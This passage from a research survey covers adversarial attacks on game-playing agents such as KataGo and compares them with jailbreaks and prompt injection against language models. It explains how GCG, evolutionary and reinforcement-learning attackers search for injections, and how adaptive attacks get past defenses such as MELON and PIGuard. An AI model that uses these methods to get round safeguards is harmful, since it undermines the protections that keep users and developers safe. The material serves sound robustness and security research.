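The attacker also searches, with 600 visits per move. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as AlphaZero would. An attacker using this search would expect its victim to avoid any trap that the attacker itself could see. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to draw the victim's moves from KataGo's own network. The attacker can then find lines of play that work only because KataGo answers them badly.

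This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it plays with search. To model KataGo with search exactly, the attacker would have to run KataGo's full search at each of the victim's turns within its own search. That multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues used the exact model in only a few experiments.

The attacker starts from random weights, so it would lose almost every game against a strong program and learn little about what works. KataGo's developers have published networks from its entire training history, which made a curriculum possible. The attacker began against a weak early network and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed 50%. In the longer of two training runs, once it could beat the strongest network, Wang and colleagues raised that network's visits in steps up to 131,072.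 The attacker's own network stayed small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network.

### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when a group has no liberties, the opponent removes it from the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules KataGo used, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in areas that only their stones border.

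The first attacker learned to enclose one corner and scatter hopeless stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules score the board almost as it stands, so KataGo gets no points for the empty area around each stray stone. KataGo passed when it appeared to have won, and the attacker then passed too and won on points.

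The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

Passing was a blunder under the rules in force, even though the loss looks like a technicality. The network receives those rules as part of its input, and they were at least as common in its training as any others. Some people have suggested that KataGo passed out of politeness, as a human player would, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play. The blunder is still weak evidence about KataGo's grasp of Go, because the attack stopped working when KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move.

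Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The pass attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. However, the patch also prevented KataGo from passing in some positions where passing was the right move. In one trial, an attacker that started from the weights of an early KataGo network learned to set up those positions, and it beat the patched program but not the original.

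### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched program, from random weights, produced a very different attack. It works like this:

1. The attacker places a small block of stones in one part of the board, where by normal standards it has no chance of surviving.
2. KataGo surrounds the block, and its surrounding stones link up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly builds a second ring around KataGo's. KataGo ignores many of these moves because it is strong in that area.
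4. KataGo's ring now has enemy stones on both sides. The attacker fills its last liberties and takes the whole ring off the board.

KataGo surrounds a block of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo can save the ring in several ways, such as capturing the block inside or connecting the ring to a safe group elsewhere. In one game that an expert on the team analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker started its block at move 20 and began the encirclement around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% and dropped sharply only very late, often one move before the capture.

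KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that such programs have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves, which hardly ever occur in normal play. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The difference broke the ring but did not change the best moves or the safety of any group, and it changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, so the shape itself causes the network's error. Results across board sizes also suggest this, since the attacker built rings only on boards of 12 × 12 and larger, the same boards on which it won.

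| | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Wins against KataGo without search** | 99.9% | 100%, patched or not |
| **Wins against KataGo at 4,096 visits** | – | 95.7% patched, 97.3% unpatched |
| **Training games** | 92,000 | 1 million |
| **Training compute, in days on one V100 chip** | 20 | 2,223 |
| **Share of KataGo's training compute** | 0.13% | 14% |

The result against the unpatched program rules out the patch as the cause. The shares of compute are more likely too high than too low, since Wang and colleagues could only put a lower limit on KataGo's training compute. Most of the compute for the cyclic attack went to the victim's searches during the practice games. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The final version still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

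The attacker both wins and loses by huge margins. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website of game records, shows ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The attacker gives away most of the board to get KataGo to build the ring, so it has almost nothing left when the ring escapes.

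### Losing to beginners

A seventh of KataGo's training compute is a lot, and with a cleverer training method, it might be enough to produce a better Go player than KataGo. Wang and colleagues did not want to count a win by a better player as an attack, so they also checked whether the attacker could beat other opponents.

A Go novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 points as black and 65.5 as white, and beat the pass attacker easily. The public could also play the cyclic attacker for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker's search still used KataGo to model its human opponents, so it predicted that they would make KataGo's mistakes. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have changed much, but they did not test one.

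The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human beginners beat the attacker. This relation is non-transitive, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, and is strong evidence that the attacker found a specific flaw in KataGo rather than simply outplaying it.

People can also use the flaw without a computer's help. Another member of the team, an expert player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. The player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. The same method worked against KataGo at 100,000 visits, and other people have since used it to beat several other Go programs.

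### Exploitability and the limits of self-play

Wins and losses against ordinary opponents say little about weaknesses of this kind. Exploitability measures them directly, by asking how an agent would do against the opponent best suited to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define an agent's shortfall as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is what the agent would get if both sides played optimally, b(π) is the best response to its policy π, and v(π, b(π)) is what it gets against that response. Exploitability is the average of δ over the two seats at the table.

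In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Its best-responding opponent always plays paper, winning 40% of the rounds and losing 30%. The opponent therefore gains an average of 0.1 points per round, which is the agent's exploitability. An agent that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

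Strong opponents can miss most of an agent's exploitability, because playing well is a different task from exploiting a particular agent. Timbers and colleagues found that a nearly optimal player of Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, won only about 30% of what a perfect exploiter would have won from a neural network that had learned the game.

Calculating exactly how much the best possible opponent could gain against an agent requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go because it has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. A trained attacker's average result gives a lower bound. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players take each color half the time, so that optimal play by both sides averages 0. The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of its games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a gain of about 0.95 per game. This is close to the maximum of 1, which an opponent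 would gain against a program that always resigned on its first move.

Exploitability alone is an unfair measure of KataGo. Timbers and colleagues point out the same problem in chess, where a strong player who loses to one particularly clever line is, in principle, as exploitable as one who always resigns. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs to find the exploit, which is why the compute figures for the attacks on KataGo matter as much as the win rates.

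In theory, some forms of self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, remove such weaknesses. If each player keeps responding optimally to the average of its opponent's past play, play in a two-player zero-sum game approaches an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. But real training uses approximate responses and a limited number of games. A rock-paper-scissors player that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without learning to mix them.

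Self-play also corrects a mistake only when the current opponent exploits it. KataGo's copies hardly ever built rings, so they gave it little practice at defending them. When a ring did appear, both players judged it with the same network, so neither had any reason to aim for it. Gleave and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a local equilibrium, in which neither player gains from a small change of strategy, and a global one, in which no change helps. Their attackers started from random weights, far from the strategies of the victim's training partners, so they could find weaknesses those partners had missed.

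The results on KataGo cast serious doubt on some researchers' argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get better. Greater transitivity would make self-play safer at high skill levels.

Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile attacked a version of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves. Like the attack on KataGo, theirs freezes the victim and uses the victim's network to predict its replies during the search. In small poker games, where the true exploitability is known, the attack recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of it. In Go, it learned to beat AlphaZero at every level of search they tried, although it took longer to find the exploit at higher levels.

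The exploit closely resembles the pass attack. The board is nearly full, AlphaZero's value network predicts a certain win, both sides pass, and the attacker wins because nobody removes the dead stones. Timbers and colleagues guess that such boards had appeared only at the very start of self-play and that AlphaZero had since forgotten that they are lost positions. Wang and colleagues cite a later version of this work in which the attack won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this AlphaZero was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman, so KataGo at 4,096 visits was a much stronger victim.

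The same method failed in chess, except against an early version of the network. That doesn't show that the later versions were robust. Timbers and colleagues believe the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game. The curriculum of weaker KataGo networks was meant to solve this problem.

### Partners, bystanders and missing moves

In Go, whatever harms one player helps the other, so an attacker can simply try to win. In a cooperative game, the players share a score, and an adversary rewarded for the victim's failure will sabotage its own play. If the two players are cooks sharing a kitchen, for example, the adversary will stand in front of the plates. This reveals nothing about the victim, since no cook could do well with such a partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.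 In one of their test games, players earn points by collecting coins of the same color. Every victim, good or bad, scored 0 with an attacker trained this way, because the attacker collected no coins.

Their remedy is to allow only adversaries that would make sense with somebody. The attacker's policy π must be a best response to at least one possible partner π′:

maximize O(π) subject to π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

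where O is the attacker's aim, such as a low score for the victim, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. Searching under this condition directly is hard, so Lauffer and colleagues add another network, the manipulator. The adversary trains only to score well together with the manipulator. The manipulator, in turn, adjusts its own play so that the habits the adversary picks up from it will fail with the victim. In a zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because beating the victim is already a best response to it.

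One test used an agent trained by self-play to cook in a small kitchen from the video game Overcooked. The agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 when paired with the new adversary. It had learned to step around its partner clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, which is also a reasonable route, so the two blocked each other. A person could easily do the same by accident, which makes this result more worrying than a failure caused by deliberate sabotage.

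Chatbots are more like the cooks than the Go players, because a user and an assistant normally want the same thing. If a tester trained a simulated user only to make an assistant fail, that user might never say what it needs. Jailbreaks avoid this problem because the attacker wants an answer and has to ask for it somehow.

An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that share a battlefield or a road with the victim but neither fight nor cooperate with it. The bystanders cannot see the victim's reward, so they learn from visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task. The victims' win rate fell by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. These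 figures do not separate the effect of confusing the victim from that of physically getting in its way, a distinction that Gleave and colleagues could draw with their blinded runner. The roles in this attack are closer to those in prompt injection than to those in a jailbreak, because a third party interferes with someone else's task.

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker that removes some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses. No ordinary opponent can do that, so the attack is closer to a broken motor, or a software service that shuts down one of its functions, than to an adversarial policy in the narrow sense. The main experiments used versions of Leduc poker in which the number of situations a player can face ranges from about 50 to 5,531. In the largest version, a DQN agent normally lost 0.09 per hand. It lost 0.63 when moves were removed at random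 and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove. The loss under the trained attacker was 2.2 times the loss under random removal in the smallest version and 4.8 times in the largest.

The harm depends on which moves the attacker removes. In the smallest version, a simpler agent lost 2.32 per hand under the trained attacker, but 1.03 when Kujur removed moves at random in the same number of situations. In a chase on a small grid, always removing "up" did the prey no harm, because the prey found another way around. An attacker that picked which move to remove at each position cut the prey's average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

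Two of Kujur's other claims are weaker. The victims did not recover with further training, but an agent that has lost its best moves may have nothing better left to learn. Without the optimal score in the reduced game, nobody can tell how much of the loss the agent could have avoided. Kujur also reports that self-play amplifies the attack, with a loss of 0.98 under self-play compared with 0.84 for a frozen opponent. The margin of error on the second figure is 0.36, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

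### How far the likeness to jailbreaks goes

Jailbreaks resemble the attacks on KataGo in that both use only permitted moves and falsify nothing, and neither requires the attacker to match the victim's abilities. A program at beginner level beats KataGo, and someone who could not write malware may still persuade a model to write it. In both cases, other people can copy a method once it is known.

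Both failures may have the same cause, which is that the victim met a situation its training hardly covered. This explanation has direct support for the cyclic attack, because breaking the ring changed KataGo's evaluation when almost nothing else about the position had changed. Showing the same for a jailbreak would require a similar experiment, with pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing and differ only in the unusual feature. Strangeness alone is a poor explanation even in games, because random and motionless opponents rarely beat most of Gleave and colleagues' robots.

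KataGo and jailbroken language models also fail in different ways. KataGo misjudged who was ahead and lost, so it failed by the standard it was trained on. A language model that answers a forbidden request may have interpreted the request correctly and given the user exactly what they wanted, while breaking its developer's rules. The mechanisms therefore differ, at least for jailbreaks in which the model recognizes what the user is asking for.

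It also affects measurement. Exploitability compares an agent's result with the value of the game under optimal play, and a conversation about a forbidden subject has no such value. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, encountered the same difference when searching for weaknesses in both kinds of system. Both searches collect a varied set of failures and mutate them to find worse ones. For agents that play video-game football, the search ranks failures by regret, which is how much better another policy would have done from the same position, and the game supplies the scores. For language models, a preference model has to judge which prompts produced the worse answers.

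## Searching for attacks, and why weak searches overstate robustness

When an attack fails, either the victim is robust or the attacker did not search well enough. Timbers and colleagues' attack on a chess program never won a game, for example, but a better search might have. A tester who tries some set of attacks T, out of the set A of all attacks that the attacker is allowed, measures the left side of

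min over a ∈ T of J(π, a) ≥ min over a ∈ A of J(π, a)

where J(π, a) is the return of policy π under attack a. The right side is how badly the victim can really do. Since T is only a part of A, a weak search can make a victim look safer than it is but not, apart from chance, more fragile. The same holds for language models, except that testers measure attack success instead of return, so the inequality points the other way.

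### How attackers search for words

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes most attacks on language models as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them by running the victim model on them, and uses the best ones to decide what to propose next. The methods differ mainly in how they generate the texts.

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, dates from 2023 and requires white-box access. It searches for a string of about 20 tokens that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the victim begin its answer by agreeing. The resulting string is usually gibberish. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token of the string. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacements will help, runs the victim on 512 of the promising ones, and keeps the best. The standard setting is 500 rounds, or 256,000 runs of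 the victim for one string.

Beam search builds the string from left to right without using gradients, keeping several unfinished versions at once. If it keeps 15 versions and tries 15 next tokens for each, it scores 225 strings and keeps the best 15 before moving to the next position. BEAST, an attack from 2024, uses beam search for jailbreaks. It needs only gray-box access, and it samples the next tokens from the victim model's predictions, which makes its strings easier to read than GCG's.

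An evolutionary search works on whole texts. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts, with their scores and the victim's responses, and writes eight new ones. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10. The program stores good attempts of different lengths and kinds separately, which keeps the search from settling on one idea too early. This attack needs only black-box access and uses far fewer resources than GCG. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries to plant a successful injection.

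Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The model had five tries per session and received the victim's output and a score after each one. It ran 32 sessions on each test case, and training then adjusted its weights to make the better-scoring texts more likely.

People search in much the same way, by trying a prompt, reading the reply and rewording. They wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, and many automated attacks now imitate how people search. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as its attacker, partly because a language model writes ordinary conversation instead of a garbled string.

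### Why gradients help less with text

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change. An attacker can change a pixel or a sensor reading by 0.001, so the prediction is usually good. But tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to replace a whole token, and the gradient predicts the effect of that less reliably.

GCG takes the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. It then has to swap in another token, whose embedding may be far away. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss, which at first rises by 2 per unit of distance toward a token one unit away. Based on the gradient, the swap should raise the loss by 2. But if the loss peaks after 0.1 units and then falls at the same rate, the swap changes it by 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6. An attacker changing pixels could stop after 0.05 units and gain 0.1, as predicted.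 On text, the gradient is therefore only a rough guide to which replacements to try, and GCG has to run the victim hundreds of times per round to find out which of them work.

The goal of an attack on a language model is also harder to express mathematically. An image attack can directly raise the probability of a wrong label, but no formula measures how harmful an answer is. GCG instead raises the probability that the answer begins agreeably, and a model can begin that way and still refuse.

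Gradient attacks can work on text. Nasr and colleagues tried GCG on one jailbreak defense and succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for their attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They still call gradient attacks unreliable and recommend searching over the text directly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection. It found such methods less effective on larger and newer models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

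The opposite was true for images, where a few lines of code reliably found better attacks than any person could. Control agents are like image models in this respect, because their observations are numbers that an attacker can change gradually.

### An attacking model as an adversarial policy

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack another model is an adversarial policy in nearly the same sense as the robots that Gleave and colleagues trained, at least in how it is trained. It earns reward when a specific, frozen victim fails, and it uses only actions available to any user or web page author.

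Both kinds of attacker also need some early success to learn from. Wang and colleagues' attacker got it by training against weak early versions of KataGo. Attackers of language models more often rely on partial credit. For instance, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker earned reward for making the target words more probable, even if the victim did not write them. Against one defense, it scored badly until it found a few texts that partly worked, then improved abruptly.

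An attacker can earn partial credit without succeeding, a drawback that a win-or-lose reward avoids. In one experiment, the attacker could choose both the phrase the victim was supposed to write and the text around it. The attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, since language models tend to continue a repetition. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

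The attackers also differ in their starting points. KataGo's attacker began with random weights and developed a style of play unlike sensible human play. An attacking language model has already learned how people write, and its successful injections often look like routine office notices that present the attacker's instructions as a step in the user's own task. Kurakin and colleagues add that attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce little variety. An attacking language model trained this way may therefore miss weaknesses that lie far from ordinary language, just as the opponents KataGo trained against never found the ring.

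### Twelve defenses and an attacker who adapts

Most developers of defenses had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose searches that were not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses with searches adapted to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

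The defenses were of four types:

- Prompting defenses add instructions. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.
- Training defenses, such as MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters, such as PIGuard, are separate networks that screen text for signs of an attack.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on a hidden test. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the planted text probably caused it.

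The original tests used different benchmarks, so their results are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues also tested seven of the defenses on one model and one benchmark, AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). AgentDojo has 97 tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. A program checks whether the agent has carried out the attacker's task. For the adaptive attack, Nasr and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on a subset of 80 cases, with at most 800 queries per case.

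| Defense added to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
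| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also block some attacks by accident, so it may lose some of its resistance when it is tuned to let more harmless text through.

MetaSecAlign is a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B with extra training. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Against the original Llama, the same search succeeded 100% of the time, so the extra training lowered the search's success rate by four percentage points.

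The results for MELON show how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its texts happened to trigger the action only in the real run. When the attacking model received a full description of MELON, it wrote texts designed to have this effect, and success rose to 95%.

The fixed attack could also miss a weakness. It never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, while the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. Someone who tested with only the fixed attack would have had no reason to add a defense and couldn't have told whether it helped.

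### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants got past every defense. In 29 scenarios where people and the evolutionary search attacked the same defended model, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario independently, whereas the search had a single run and its results vary a lot between runs. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

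The contest also shows why the average success rate is a poor measure of security. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked with no defense and 0.4% worked with MELON in place. Some attacks therefore still succeeded against MELON, and an attacker who has found one text that works can keep using it.

Some defenses withstand adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended setups over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Checking an answer for particular secrets is a much narrower task than recognizing every possible malicious instruction. Another group of defenses, which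 suits fewer tasks, fixes the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left this group out of their test because most of the attacks they used could not succeed against this design.

Practice has changed only partly since then. *TERM* (2026), a jailbreak defense, uses the same attack texts against every defense on a given model, so that differences in results come from the defenses. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how well any defense would work against an attacker who had studied it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes attackers who do not know about the defense, those who know that one exists, and those who know its exact rule. It explicitly claims no robustness against the last group.

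### The same model against better attackers

Kurakin and colleagues reported that, by the fall of 2026, fewer than 1% of the injections carried over from a large public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They asked whether this meant that prompt injection was solved or that the attacks were outdated.

Kurakin and colleagues' test has 100 scenarios. In one, the user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the planted text tries to make it record a set of blood pressure readings. The attacker's goals are deliberately harmless because the researchers wanted to test only whether the model sticks to the user's task. A model that has fallen for an injection might still refuse to delete someone's files because it recognizes the harm. An attack counts as successful if the model calls the tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the values the attacker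 wanted.

The attacker is a group of 16 language model agents in eight teams. Each team starts with a different strategy, and the agents share notes and can see the best attempts so far. Together they have up to 320 tries per scenario.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries when the attacker was any of three smaller Gemini models. When Argon was the attacker, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 by the end of the full budget. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance over 150 tries fell from 76% against the weakest of these attackers to 34% against Argon. It fell to 5% when the attackers could also add strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios to their list. For each model, measured robustness varied with the attacker, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

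These rates don't measure harmful behavior, because the goals were harmless and Google had switched off the protections that surround the Gemini models in its products. They also don't show that programs now search better than people, because the contest figure of less than 1% comes from reusing old attacks, while the agents developed new ones for each scenario.

### The same lesson in control tasks

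Researchers studying control agents have long used adaptive attackers such as SA-RL and PA-AD, whose strength depends on training settings like the learning rate and update size. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) measured how much these settings affect the attackers' strength.

Researchers trained agents with six different defenses and attacked each with PA-AD under 432 combinations of settings. For each defense, they listed the most damaging 5% of combinations (about 22). They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of different entries in both. Two lists of 22 that shared four entries would have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so the best settings against one agent are often not among the best against another. Tuning an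 attack on an old defense and reusing it on a new one therefore tends to make the new defense look more robust than it is.

Andam and colleagues therefore used 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, whereas earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. These were 1,296 PA-AD attackers (432 combinations with three random seeds each), 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers, which use an older method that learns a value function and picks perturbations that lower it. Testing six training methods on one simulated robot took about 8,300 processor-hours, nearly a year on a single processor.

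Some of the results for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, show what a narrower test would have missed:

| Training method | Return without an attack | Worst under Robust SARSA | Worst under SA-RL | Worst under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

PA-ATLA trains an agent alongside a PA-AD attacker. That agent looks very robust under SA-RL, keeping about four fifths of its return, but the older Robust SARSA attack removes nearly three quarters of it. SA-RL is the strongest attack on the other two agents. Across all six methods and three robots, Robust SARSA was the strongest attack in ten of the 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD had the most attackers. Evaluations therefore need a varied set of attacks, not just a newer one. Some of the margins are tiny,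 and returns on Walker2d vary by as much as 2,000 points, so the exact count matters less than the fact that no attack was clearly the strongest overall.

The statistic used to summarize results across attackers also affects which agent looks more robust. In one comparison of five agents, the average and the median over all attackers both favored an agent that a few attackers could make fail catastrophically. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result together with the conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, which is the average return over the most damaging fraction α of the attackers. With 432 attackers and α = 0.05, this is the average over about the worst 22. On Walker2d, their own training method, Advis, did better than SA-Reg for α up to 0.02 and worse for larger values. The same issue arises in the MELON contest, where the average submission failed but the best one succeeded.

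Far fewer attackers might be enough. Andam and colleagues also tried up to 56 random combinations of settings for Robust SARSA attacks on PA-ATLA agents. The random picks never beat the full grid, but they got closer to it as the number of combinations grew. The full grid gives only an upper limit on an agent's true worst-case return, since settings outside it might do more damage.

A programming error can also weaken a search. Several defenses search during training for the perturbation that most changes the agent's behavior. One common method starts at the true observation, where the change in behavior and its gradient are both zero, so it adds random noise to move the search away from that point. Andam and colleagues found that an early and widely copied program made this noise far too small. Early in training, when the steps were also small, the search could hardly leave its starting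 point.

### Defenses that the attacker never studied

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a shared set of programs for testing control agents. Its benchmark combines six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defense conditions, for a total of 192 combinations with 600 episodes each. The agents land a spacecraft in LunarLander or drive on a simulated highway. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well over a range of perturbation budgets as it does without attack or defense.

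The most successful defense on LunarLander averages the last three observations. Against PGD, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, it raised the score of an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) from 0.590 to 0.752. But the software gives the attack only the agent's policy, not the defense, so the attack computes each perturbation as if the agent acted on the current observation alone. Averaging shrinks a perturbation to a third if it appears in only one observation, but leaves it unchanged if it stays the same in all three. An attacker who knew about the averaging could take this into account, so 0.752 is probably too high. Testing a language model's defense with a fixed list of prompts has the same problem.

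One result suggests that the attacks were weak. A DQN agent scored 0.793 under the one-step fast gradient sign method and 0.848 under ten-step PGD, although more steps should make an attack stronger. Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that a single step is enough, but that does not explain why ten steps were less effective. Their PGD uses steps of ε/10, so it reaches the full perturbation budget only if the gradient points the same way every time, whereas the one-step attack always uses the full budget. Both attacks also aim to change the agent's immediate action rather than lower its return, and the perturbation that changes the action most need not lower the return most.

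Several defenses did more damage than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations lowered the DQN agent's score on LunarLander to about −2. No attack had much effect on the SAC agent on the highway, which scored about 1.00, but the same detector lowered its score to between 0.15 and 0.17. PIGuard has a similar drawback in language models, where it blocks some attacks but also a good deal of ordinary work.

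A high score can also mean the agent has learned very little. The highway agent trained with PPO scored 1.000 under every attack and every defense, even those that badly distorted other agents' observations. The simplest explanation is that its actions hardly depend on what it observes. An attacker would then have nothing to exploit, as with the coin-flipping agent in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example.

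### Robustness or obscured gradients

Image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning can appear robust to PGD. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to guess labels, giving it a reward of 1 for each correct guess and making half of the guesses during training random. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy under PGD was 5% with ordinary training and 56% with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91% to 89%.

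The gain nearly vanished when Zou and colleagues changed the attack:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images altered to fool an ordinarily trained network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

*Accuracy under attack; the attacks do not all use the same budget, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful*

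The harmful perturbations still exist, but reinforcement learning has mostly made them harder to find with PGD. Zou and colleagues found that successive steps of the attack on the ordinary network point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they add up. In the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity is about −0.2, so the steps partly cancel, and the gradients are about a sixth as large. Researchers on image classifiers call this kind of effect obfuscated gradients and have known since 2018 that it gives a false sense of security. A common sign is that an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does.

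When adversarial training was added to both methods, the networks trained with reinforcement learning were more accurate than the ordinary ones even under the stronger attacks. Their accuracy was 36% against 25% under APGD, and 32% against 20% under the Square Attack. Zou and colleagues credit the combination of reinforcement learning and adversarial training. But they trained the reinforcement learning networks for 2,000 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 100, so the reinforcement learning networks were also trained on many more adversarial examples, which may explain some of the difference.

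These networks only label images, but reinforcement learning did not protect the Atari agents that Huang and colleagues attacked. There is also little reason to expect reinforcement learning alone to make language models robust.

### Whether an objective score is enough

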